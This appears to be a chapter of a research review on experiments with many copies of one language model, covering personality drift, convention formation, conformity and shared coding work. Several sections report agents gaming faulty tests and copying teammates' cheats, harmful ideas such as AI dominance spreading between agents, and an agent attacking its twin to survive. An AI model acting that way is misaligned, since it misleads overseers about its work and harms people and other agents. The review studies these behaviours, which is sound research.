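Different histories make copies diverge only if enough of each history reaches the model's context. In *Entropy in Conversational AI* (Cochinescu, 2026), twin agents on a very small model had different sequences of experiences. The software reduced each history to twelve numbers and gave the model a description based on them, without the earlier dialogue. The measured separation between the twins was 0.003 (95 percent confidence interval −0.011 to 0.019), so the experiment detected no divergence. A larger model might have responded more strongly to the same description.

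### Agents that start with no assigned differences

The agents in Alisch and colleagues' society had different personas from the start. In other simulations, agents start with no persona or memories, and researchers look for individuality that develops on its own.

*Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2024), an early example, placed ten agents, all copies of a small Llama 2 model, at random points on a 50-by-50 grid. At every step, each agent wrote a message to any agents nearby, updated a summary of its situation, and chose where to move. The agents soon began to talk about things that did not exist, such as a cave and a hidden treasure, and these inventions spread among neighbours.

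The researchers gave the agents the Myers-Briggs test, which sorts people into 16 personality types, before and after 100 steps. At the start, nine agents tested as INFJ and the tenth as INTJ. By the end, they had five different types, and none had kept its original one. The agents' memories had also diverged, while their messages clustered around a few common topics.

At the start, eight of the ten agents gave identical answers to all 93 questions. But their prompts differed slightly, because each contained the agent's own name and position. On three of the test's four scales, the initial answers were also close to an even split, so a few changed answers could give an agent a new type. The best evidence that interaction mattered is that fewer types developed in a version where agents couldn't exchange messages.

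In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) used a more capable model, GPT-4o, and measured behaviour. Twenty agents started with no memories, around a bar that became uncomfortable when 12 or more were inside. Nobody told them to go in or stay out. In one run, several agents remained outside until the end, and Agent 18 repeatedly left the crowded bar, announcing that it was making space for the others. As in the Llama 2 simulation, the agents' memories stayed individual while their messages fell into common patterns.

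Much of what looks like personality here may come from an agent's position. Across ten runs, agents inside the bar chose to stay 76.5 percent of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4 percent when it was crowded. Agents that had been inside longer were also more likely to stay after it filled up. An agent that leaves once and records this in its memory has a reason to leave again, so a role like Agent 18's could develop from a single chance decision. The study doesn't test this, and the role appeared in one run, so nobody knows how often it would recur.

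Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, found that agents also varied in when they reproduced. Their agents gathered energy on a grid and could use 150 units to produce offspring. Although all had the same initial prompt, most reproduced as soon as they had enough energy, while a substantial minority first built up much larger reserves. Here too, agents in different places had different opportunities, so chance and surroundings could explain some of the variety. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLife*, report that six agents running for months on the open internet also became distinct individuals, but the study had no controlled comparison.

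These simulations show that copies can become distinguishable even when no one assigns them differences. If those differences came from lasting personalities, each agent would keep its distinctive behavior after trading places and memories with another, but none of the simulations shows this.

### How many independent copies a group is worth

Researchers often treat each agent in a simulation as a separate data point. This overstates the evidence if the agents influence one another. Suppose $n$ copies each give a measurement with variance $\sigma^2$, and the correlation between any two is $r$. The variance of their average is

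$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $m$ independent copies has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent copies:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Eight copies with a correlation of $r = 0.5$ are equivalent to $8/4.5$, or about 1.8, independent copies. Adding more copies soon stops helping, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$.

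| Correlation | 8 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 7.5 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlations that Zheng and colleagues measured were far below 0.5. In runs with conversation, the correlations for the amount of drift were −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton. If the negative value is counted as zero, 64 copies were equivalent to 64 independent ones in Greenfield and about 52 in Riverton. The highest correlation, 0.129, was probably due to chance, because it came from silent copies, which could not have influenced one another.

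This part of the paper's evidence therefore doesn't fully support its title. The copies clearly changed over 30 rounds, but that doesn't show that they depended on one another, because the solitary copies changed nearly as much without any contact. The best sign of dependence is the wording that copies shared with their own group. The correlation could also be higher for other measures, such as the final budget, than for drift.

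Even so, the advice to count each run as one data point is sound. Nobody knows the correlation before running the experiment, and a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of it. One run with a thousand agents may contain little more information than a run with ten, so repeating the whole simulation is usually better than adding agents.

Alisch and colleagues ran their fifty-agent world ten times from the same starting conditions. Twenty-three pairs of agents became lasting partners in at least four of the ten worlds, about twice the 12 expected from how sociable each agent was. Those partnerships depended partly on which two agents were involved, whereas most partnerships formed in only one world. A single run would not have distinguished the two kinds. When the worlds were run with Llama 4 Scout, no pair became lasting partners in four or more of the ten.

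### What the questionnaires can show about goals

A questionnaire can detect whether a copy's history affects its answers on unrelated subjects. Because it is short and its wording is fixed, researchers can give it to every copy at temperature zero and compare the results. But they first need to check that a model answers it consistently. When GLM-4.7-Flash answered Zheng and colleagues' questionnaire twice with an identical prompt, its scores changed by 4.85 units, not far below the 5.67 expected from random answers.

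Even consistent scores are weak evidence about a copy's goals. Psychologists designed the questionnaire for people, and a copy that now rates itself as more neurotic may still want the same budget as before. Zheng and colleagues describe the drift as a change in how the model responds in its role. They measured it right after the conversations, so it may fade once a copy moves on to other work.

The diverging budgets seem closer to a difference in goals, but each half of the committee had read a different brief, and the researchers did not show both briefs to everyone to see whether the two halves would still disagree.

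Self-descriptions that explicitly list values and goals have a similar problem. *MICROVERSE* (Ng, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gave 25 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 different personas, from deeply helpful to ruthless, and placed them in a desert where water was scarce. Each agent had a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, which it could rewrite when it reflected on its memories. In one set of runs, the agents added 111 moral boundaries, 27 of them about not deceiving themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

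These agents were assigned differences from the start, so the study is about how identities drift rather than how individuality arises from nothing. Drift was also rare over short periods, with only 8 of 75 agents rewriting their profiles in a separate set of 40-step runs. A few ruthless agents added rules that protected others, which may reflect the model's training to be helpful and harmless. The prompt could also have encouraged such edits by showing each agent its old and current profiles side by side. Ng and colleagues state that an edited profile does not show that an agent has acquired a lasting value or acts differently.

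Behaviour when interests conflict is better evidence of a copy's goals, but it can also mislead. In another of Masumori and Ikegami's experiments, two agents running the same model stood next to each other with little energy left and no food. With GPT-4o, one agent attacked the other for its energy in 83 percent of trials. This looks like an indexical goal of keeping oneself alive at a twin's expense, but the rate fell to 17 percent when the prompt framed the situation as a game. The weights were the same in both cases, so a few words of context could cause a difference this large between two copies even if neither has a stable goal of its own.

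## Experiments: what copies pick up from one another

A few words of context can change what a copy does, and in a group many of those words come from other copies. This influence can make the copies more alike if they all read the same messages, but it can split the group into parts that behave differently if each copy reads only its neighbours' messages.

### Agreeing on a name

Copies can agree on an arbitrary choice, such as a name for something, without anyone making it for them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed this with the naming game, which researchers had earlier run with people. In each round, software picks two of 24 copies at random, and each copy chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. A copy's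 context lists only its last five encounters, and the prompt doesn't mention a larger group.

Copies that picked letters at random would match 10 percent of the time. With three of the four models tested, all 24 copies were using the same letter by round 15, after at most a few dozen encounters each. Groups of 200 reached agreement about as quickly.

The copies mostly followed a simple rule. In a version with two letters, a copy that matched in its first encounter kept its letter 99.4 percent of the time, and a copy that failed to match switched 97.3 percent of the time. A letter that is slightly ahead therefore matches more often, so more copies adopt it. (Letters are harmless, but copies that set prices could in principle settle on a high price in a similar way.)

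Groups settled on some letters more often than others. When the copies could use the whole alphabet, groups settled on A, which the copies favoured from the start. With a list of ten letters that left out A, fresh copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no measurable preference, but groups still favoured certain letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced this to how copies respond to their histories. In one test, a copy that had said M to a partner's Q, and then Q to a partner's M, chose M next in 85 percent of cases. When the researchers swapped the two letters throughout that history, the copy chose Q in only 45 percent of cases. This preference appears only once copies have a history, so testing them with empty memories would miss it.

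### How group size changes the outcome

A follow-up paper, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), examined how the result depends on the number of copies. Running thousands of live copies would have cost too much, so the team recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words in all 1,365 possible states of a five-encounter memory, then simulated copies that chose words with those probabilities. The simulations closely matched runs with live models.

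The table shows their results for GPT-4o with the words "White" and "African". A fresh copy has almost no preference between the two. The last column follows from the middle one. If a group settles on "African" with probability $p$, two separate groups settle on the same word with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

| Copies in the group | Group settles on "African" | Two separate groups settle on the same word |
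|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 52% |
| 10 | 72% | 60% |
| 100 | 98% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

Copies within a group end up alike at every size in the table. Separate small groups often differ from each other, because chance determines which word becomes more common, but large groups rarely do.

Chance matters less in a large group because random choices average out. If each of $N$ copies starts by flipping a fair coin, the share that picks a given word typically differs from one half by about $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, which is 16 percentage points for ten copies but only 1.6 points for 1,000. Copies also respond unevenly to their histories, in a way that consistently favours the same word. In a small group, the other word can gain a large enough early lead by chance to spread to everyone before this bias has much effect, but in a large group early leads are too small for that to happen.

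For an infinitely large group, chance drops out altogether. Let $x_k$ be the share of copies whose memory is in state $k$, and $P_k(i,j)$ the probability that a copy in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting a copy in state $j$. Then

$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i \sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j)$$

The first term counts copies that leave state $k$, and the sum counts copies that arrive in it. Once all copies agree on a word, their memories stop changing, so agreement on either word is a fixed point of this equation. For most models and word pairs, either agreement is stable only on the favoured word, or it is stable on both words but the usual starting point leads to the favoured one.

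The group size at which the outcome becomes certain was two copies for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for a Qwen model with "Black" and "White". Interaction can also reverse a preference. A single copy of Llama 3.1 prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". In a few cases, such as large Llama groups with "old" and "young", many groups never settled.

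A developer who tests ten copies might therefore see a mild tendency that becomes certain with thousands of copies. The exact thresholds probably don't apply to other tasks, because the game offers only two words and the researchers chose pairs known to bring out bias.

### Network shape and memory length

In those two studies any copy could meet any other, which is rare in real systems. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) let each of 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash meet only three fixed neighbours. They ran the naming game 432 times on eight networks, with copies that remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters.

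Four of the networks mixed the copies well. The other four, which were more centralised or had tight clusters, ended with more rival letters still in use. Longer memory also left more rival letters on both kinds of network, because copies kept outdated evidence.

With a memory of ten, the clustered networks stopped changing after 190 encounters on average, compared with 615 for the well-mixed ones, but their clusters had settled on different letters. With a memory of two, the well-mixed networks settled sooner (419 encounters compared with 926) and came closer to agreeing on a single letter.

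Anyone who measured only how often linked copies match would miss such a split. In clustered networks with a memory of ten, linked copies still matched 89 percent of the time. Copies that sat between clusters received conflicting signals, and they matched less often than other copies in all eight networks.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also took 240 histories from these games, at points where the group had not yet agreed, and gave them to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as the Gemini copy had in 95 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did in 94 percent. Copies of one model with different histories often chose different letters, so in this game the choice depended more on the history than on the weights.

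### Following a majority

In other experiments, a copy sees what everyone else has chosen. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave every copy in a group one of two meaningless options at random. They then repeatedly showed one copy a list of all the others' choices and asked it to choose again. Let $m$ be the share of copies on the first option minus the share on the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first option was close to

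$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

where $\beta$, the majority force, measures how strongly a copy follows the crowd.

Suppose 60 percent of the copies hold the first option, so $m = 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 2, the next copy has a 69 percent chance of picking that option, so the majority tends to grow. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the chance is 55 percent and the majority tends to shrink. The turning point is $\beta = 1$, but complete agreement needs a higher $\beta$, about $(\ln N)/2$ in a group of $N$ copies.

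The majority force usually fell as the group grew, and beyond a certain group size a model's copies stopped reaching agreement. That limit was about 30 copies for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000, the largest group tested. These models are all old, and the more capable ones reached agreement in larger groups, so current models may well have higher limits.

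Large groups fail to agree here, although they agree reliably in the naming game. A possible reason is that a copy in the naming game meets one partner at a time, whatever the group's size, while here it has to read a list that grows with the group. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that copies misread these longer lists: they recognise a strong majority at any group size but increasingly miss a weak one as the group grows. This explanation remains unsettled, because De Marzo and colleagues had found that longer lists made no major difference in simple counting tasks. If the explanation is right, giving each copy the totals instead of the list should remove the limit on group size.

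Agreeing on a meaningless option is also very different from teamwork. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results don't show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

When the options mean something, a copy has a leaning of its own that may oppose the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added this to the formula as a bias $h$:

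$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\right\}$$

The experiments tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. In one case, groups of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between two positions on how to classify gender. When the copies started evenly split, every group ended up on the same side. When 90 percent started on the other side, virtually every group stayed there, and when 70 percent did, some groups stayed and others switched. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, no starting majority for fossil fuels lasted.

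The copies in these groups had the same weights and no memory of earlier steps. Only the list of current choices kept one group on one side and another on the opposite side. The researchers also took a group of 50 and added 35 agents that never changed their answer. When they later removed these agents, the group stayed on the side the agents had pushed it to.

De Marzo and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that a group has gone against its own usual leaning, not that it has gone against human values. For Gemma, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell in the range where a group can get stuck this way.

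### Which answers a majority can change

Current models also follow majorities, but mainly when the majority's answer is one they might have given anyway. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) had six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each fill the blank in a sentence 100 times. The models then chose from four words, first without seeing any other answers and then after reading that one to ten other participants had all picked a particular word.

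The effect depended on the word. If the model itself had written the word in at least 5 percent of the open trials, one participant raised its share by 22 percentage points and ten participants raised it by 49. If the model had never written the word but its meaning was close to that of the model's favourite, ten participants raised its share by 30 points. Words with a very different meaning gained nothing. Most of the effect came from the first five participants.

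A reported majority therefore has the most influence where sampling would otherwise make copies differ. Suppose each copy chooses between two words with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so two copies agree 58 percent of the time. If a reported majority for the less likely word raises that word's probability by 49 percentage points, the probabilities become 0.21 and 0.79, and two copies agree 67 percent of the time. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a series of small, plausible steps could lead a model further than one large step, but they did not test this.

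The evidence that models give extra weight to their own kind is weak. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models by showing each one seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3 percent of the time. The rate rose to 16.7 percent when labels put the peers in the model's own group and fell to 7.6 percent when labels put them in another group. Some of the groups were arbitrary, such as "blue" and "green". When the label named the model's own family, the rise was about as large but not statistically significant. No label described the peers as identical copies.

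A lone dissenter reduced the model's conformity less than it reduces people's. When one member of the model's own group gave the correct answer against a majority from that group, the model still adopted the wrong answer 16.4 percent of the time. Asking the model to reason step by step worked better. This cut conformity to an unlabelled majority by half, to 6.7 percent, and removed most of the effect of group labels.

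### Conversations that stop going anywhere

Copies that talk long enough without a task may keep returning to the same subjects. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and did this three times for each of five models. They turned each ten-round stretch of text into a vector that represents its meaning. They measured the distance between two stretches as one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way.

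The copies kept using new words, but their last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from the first ten. Separate runs also stayed close to one another. Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and length, moved 0.14 further from their starting point than the copies did, on the same scale.

The range of meanings within a stretch of conversation shrank by only 0.02 on a scale that runs to 1, so "collapse" is a strong word for what happened. Mostly, the conversations did not move on to new ideas.

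None of the 13 remedies reliably helped, including mixing model families, adding more copies and injecting outside material every 30 rounds. When the temperature of one model, Phi-4, was raised from 0 to 2, its vocabulary grew 36-fold, but its semantic diversity within a run fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

A single copy that read only its own output also moved early and then slowed down, so copies can get stuck without interacting. Similarly, in Zheng and colleagues' budget experiment, solitary copies drifted nearly as much as those that talked. An operator who wants varied ideas shouldn't expect them from several groups of copies left to talk among themselves.

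### Copying a teammate's cheat

A forbidden behaviour can also spread between copies. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and preregistered them, fixing the design and predictions in advance. The agents ran on six commercial models, but 16,129 used the same one, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could pass the faulty test only by cheating, for example by making the program return the wrong answer whenever it received that test's input.

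Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those whose record held only honest work.

The teammate's cheat accounts for only part of the rise from 7 to 94 percent. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions and left the record empty, only 4 of 68 team agents did.

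A fairer comparison comes from an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No cheats in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

One cheat still had a very large effect on all three models.

An accepted cheat can influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by providing working code, and the experiments support both. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent, so the apparent permission mattered. Agents also often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, much as some agents in the Hugging Face attack cited their peers. But permission wasn't necessary. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it rejected all but one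 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

### Cheats and rule-followers with the same weights

Every agent in a small team could read the same record. To see what happens when agents read only part of the group's work, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. In each network, one planted agent always cheated and 64 others always submitted honest code.

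Cheating spread on one of the two problems. When the honest agents stayed silent, 11 percent of the live agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did so three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

These agents had the same weights and the same rule in their instructions, yet they split into cheats and rule-followers, largely according to what they had seen. Their separate views of the group made them diverge, whereas the shared record in the small teams changed what the copies did but left them about as alike as before. If 7 percent of copies cheat, as they did when working alone, two copies picked at random behave alike 87 percent of the time. If 94 percent cheat because they have all seen an accepted cheat, the figure is 89 percent. In a network where 30 percent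 cheat, it is only 58 percent.

The gap between 44 and 2 percent is weaker evidence of causation than the team experiments, because Vaid chose the first cheater's position but not which agents later had a cheating neighbour. Some agents also cheated without seeing anyone else cheat. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none of the agents with an empty record did.

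Warnings worked well if they came early enough. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents kept cheating at 12 percent instead of 30. In a team whose record had no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning. Vaid therefore recommends that a system label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

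### How far the habit carries

Vaid also gave copies a second problem, with an empty record. Among copies that still had the first conversation in context, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh copy took over with only the first copy's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent, so the notes passed on little of the tendency to cheat, if any.

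This suggests that the copies behaved differently because of what was in their contexts, and gives little reason to think they had acquired different goals. Notes could still pass on a cheat if they recorded the method in detail, and a memory store that keeps whole transcripts would pass on more than a summary does.

Cheating also did not spread on the other problem Vaid used in the networks, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. All his tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments he planted the first cheat himself. The results therefore show how cheating spreads once it has started, but not how often it starts in ordinary use.

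The model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Different histories can lead some copies to cheat and others to follow the rules only if the model cheats in some of the contexts its copies encounter.

Anthropic's models sometimes copy cheating from teammates more than OpenAI's do. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models until they learned to cheat, then showed the resulting code to other models as examples from a teammate. One kind of cheat added a configuration file that made failed tests count as passed. Depending on how many examples it saw, Claude Opus 4.7 used this cheat in 51 to 85 percent of its own submissions, and Claude Opus 5 in 15 to 17 percent. GPT-5.5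 did so in less than 1 percent.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because no model was tested for copying in both, and the cheats were different. The form of the cheat matters a great deal. When the examples ended the test program early instead, Claude Opus 4.7 copied them in only 15 to 19 percent of submissions. Hu and colleagues also note that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it can't work out how to do it. That is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments, since the model identified the faulty test every time.

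### Whether a cheat survives being passed on

Hu and colleagues also tested whether a cheat lasts after the agent that introduced it has left. They set up chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing submissions. After the first step, every agent in a chain was a copy of the same ordinary model.

On the full set of tasks, honest solutions gradually replaced the cheats. On tasks that the model usually failed to solve honestly, cheating persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one cheat became more common along the chain, and the agents justified it more often and more persuasively.

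A short calculation shows why the difficulty of the task matters. Suppose each agent sees $k$ examples and a small share $x$ of all the passing submissions are cheats. The chance that an agent sees one is about $kx$. If $\theta_1$ is the probability that it then cheats, and $u_0$ is the probability that it solves the task honestly when it has seen no cheat, the share of cheats among the next agents' passing submissions is roughly

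$$x' \approx \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}\,x$$

The cheat spreads if $k\theta_1$ is larger than $u_0$. With five examples and a 10 percent chance of copying, $k\theta_1$ is 0.5. If the copies solve 80 percent of tasks honestly ($u_0 = 0.8$), the share of cheats shrinks at each step by a factor of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If they solve only 30 percent honestly, it grows by a factor of about 1.7. Cheating can therefore die out on easy tasks but spread on hard ones, even when the chance of copying is the same.

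### The spread of harmful ideas

Agents have a reason to copy a cheat because it helps them finish their task, but an idea that has nothing to do with the task has to spread by persuasion. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such ideas spread, using an automated search to find messages that agents would adopt and pass on. Some of the ideas were benign, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the belief that AI should dominate people.

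In one setting, six agents shared a coding project, and one started with an idea in its instructions. The researchers counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the idea. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones. Copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 took up the cause of whales but not AI dominance, while copies of Gemini 3 Flash took up both. Some of the Gemini copies stopped coding and discussed how to convert or exclude those that had not joined.

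The other setting was a chain in which agents met in pairs and lost their context after each session, so an idea could survive only in files. The results showed that where a memory store puts a note can matter as much as the note's content. When an agent had stored the message in a file that the software loads into its instructions, it converted the next agent 55 percent of the time. The rate fell to 17 percent when the agent had stored the message in some other file, usually because the agent never brought the subject up.

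The ideas also changed on the way. In one chain, a message about the dominance of American technology turned into a statement that the agents' existence depended on stable Linux infrastructure. A message kept its meaning over many steps mainly when it told each agent to copy the text word for word. (Other research has found that a model can also pick up another's dispositions from text that doesn't visibly mention them.)

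Agents with no task or defined character were the easiest to convert. Agents with work to do often got distracted and forgot to pass the message on. More capable models tended to resist better, but not always. GPT-5.4 rejected AI dominance in the coding project, but in the chain it was about as likely as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to pass on messages that asked for a particular action.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost completely immune, even when the researchers searched for new messages that would get past the warning. Warned agents sometimes persuaded an agent that had adopted the message to delete it from its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge the risk real but currently limited. Their search found no message that spread well through posts on a simulated social network. On Moltbook, a real social network for AI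 agents, they found several attempts but no evidence that any spread very far.

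## Experiments: copies on shared work and under conflicting orders

When copies build something together, many of their small choices are splitting tasks, even if nobody planned them that way. In an early trial, Anthropic had 30 copies of one model start work on a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name a branch, a separate line of work in the version-control system Git. A branch can have almost any name, but 18 of the 30 copies chose "mvp-game-loop". Those 18 copies form 153 of the 435 possible pairs, so two copies picked at random had at least a 35 percent chance of choosing the same name.

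Larger choices coincided too. When copies wrote short fiction with no guidance on the subject, several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, each copy had to create something impressive. More than half built either a ray tracer, which draws pictures by simulating light, or a compiler (a program that translates code into a form that computers can run) able to compile itself. These copies could have asked one another what they were building, but they still duplicated projects and then ran into similar failures. (Copies also settled on a single strategy in a prisoner's dilemma and matched one another's prices in a pricing game.)

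The most wasteful case involved job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The copies had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Identical weights probably explain only part of this, because any agent has a reason to ask more often when its rivals do, but some agents in a group of different models might have held back. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the agents' prompts and on how willing the model is to cooperate.

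Copies sometimes can't divide a task among themselves. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler over two weeks. A copy claimed a task by adding a file with the task's name to a shared folder, and if two copies claimed the same task, Git forced the second to pick another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, but compiling the core of the Linux operating system was one giant task. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 copies made no more progress than one would have.

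Carlini solved this by having an existing compiler compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. The copies then found different bugs in different files. The random selection served as the private coin does in the theory of symmetry breaking, except that the software made the random choice instead of the copies. Copies of different models would probably have needed the same help, since one bug was blocking all of them.

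### Searching for software flaws

The 45 copies that Anthropic set to look for security flaws also started from one prompt, but they divided the work much better. They searched 15 open-source projects and could choose where to look. For comparison, independent copies each searched an assigned section of the code, without a forum. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent copies found 21.

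That comparison favors the group, which used about four times as many tokens and searched a larger area. The independent copies had to look in the core folders, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside them. The table roughly corrects for both differences.

| Arrangement | Flaws found | Tokens used | Tokens per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with a forum, all code | 266 | 27 million | 102,000 |
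| Group with a forum, core folders only | about 133 | 27 million | 203,000 |
| Independent copies, core folders | 21 | 6.5 million | 310,000 |

The middle row counts all the group's tokens, including those it spent outside the core folders, so it probably understates the group's efficiency within them. Anthropic judges the two methods comparable within the core folders. A stronger claim would be unwise, because each method was run only once and the only correction for area is "roughly half".

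The group could choose its targets and had a forum, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two advantages. A third arrangement, with 45 copies that could search anywhere but couldn't talk, would have shown how much the forum contributed. The two methods had only 12 flaws in common, so the group missed 9 of the 21 that the independent copies found, despite its larger budget. An operator might therefore do best to use both methods.

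The behaviour of the copies in the group diverged in a useful way. They built themselves tools and learned to specialise in particular types of flaw, though nobody had assigned specialities. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future. But it doesn't make up for a weaker model, as a group of Claude Opus 4.8 copies found only 41 flaws. Carlini instead assigned the roles himself. One copy removed duplicated code, for example, while another kept the documentation up to date.

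### Working on the same code

When copies search for flaws, one copy's miss doesn't spoil the others' searches, but programmers on a shared project depend on each other's code. To test copies on this kind of work, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 spend 12 hours building a text-based open-world fantasy game for a web browser. Some groups were only told to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had one copy as chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

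The groups differed more in how they worked, which Anthropic measured in two ways. One was the share of proposed changes that the copies merged into the main version of the game. The other, code sharing, was how far a copy worked in files that others had mostly written. If copy $i$ wrote a fraction $f_{ik}$ of file $k$, its score is

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_k f_{ik}(1-f_{ik})}{\sum_k f_{ik}}$$

Suppose a copy wrote all of one file and a fifth of another. Its score is $(1 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.8)/1.2$, or about 0.13. A copy that works only in its own files scores 0, and one that makes only small contributions to other copies' files scores close to 1. A group's score is the median of its copies' scores.

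Merge rate and code sharing need to be considered together. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked in the same files, but their changes often conflicted and were then abandoned. With 80 copies, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were merged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely because each copy kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing.

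Keeping to separate files is a sensible way to avoid collisions, but it fails when two jobs need the same lines of code. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built 155 pairs of requests to test this in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants the option of descending order. The code can easily do both, but if two agents each rewrite the same sorting command, their versions will conflict.

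In 85 of the pairs, the requests change the same code in this way. In the other 70, the two pieces of code have to fit together, for example by using the same data format. The table shows how often agents running Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests.

| | Code that has to fit together | Changes to the same code |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two copies at once, each with one request | 57% | 16% |

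The copies could do the work. Each usually passed the tests for its own request, and a single copy that could debug with the tests solved nearly every pair of requests. But neither copy knew what the other was doing. Telling each copy that the other existed didn't help significantly, and letting them send messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Mediratta and colleagues found that agents usually wrote about the right subjects, but read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. Having identical weights did not make the copies' designs compatible, just as it did not give Alice and Bob a common code in the Cat and Dog game.

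### Facts that only one copy knows

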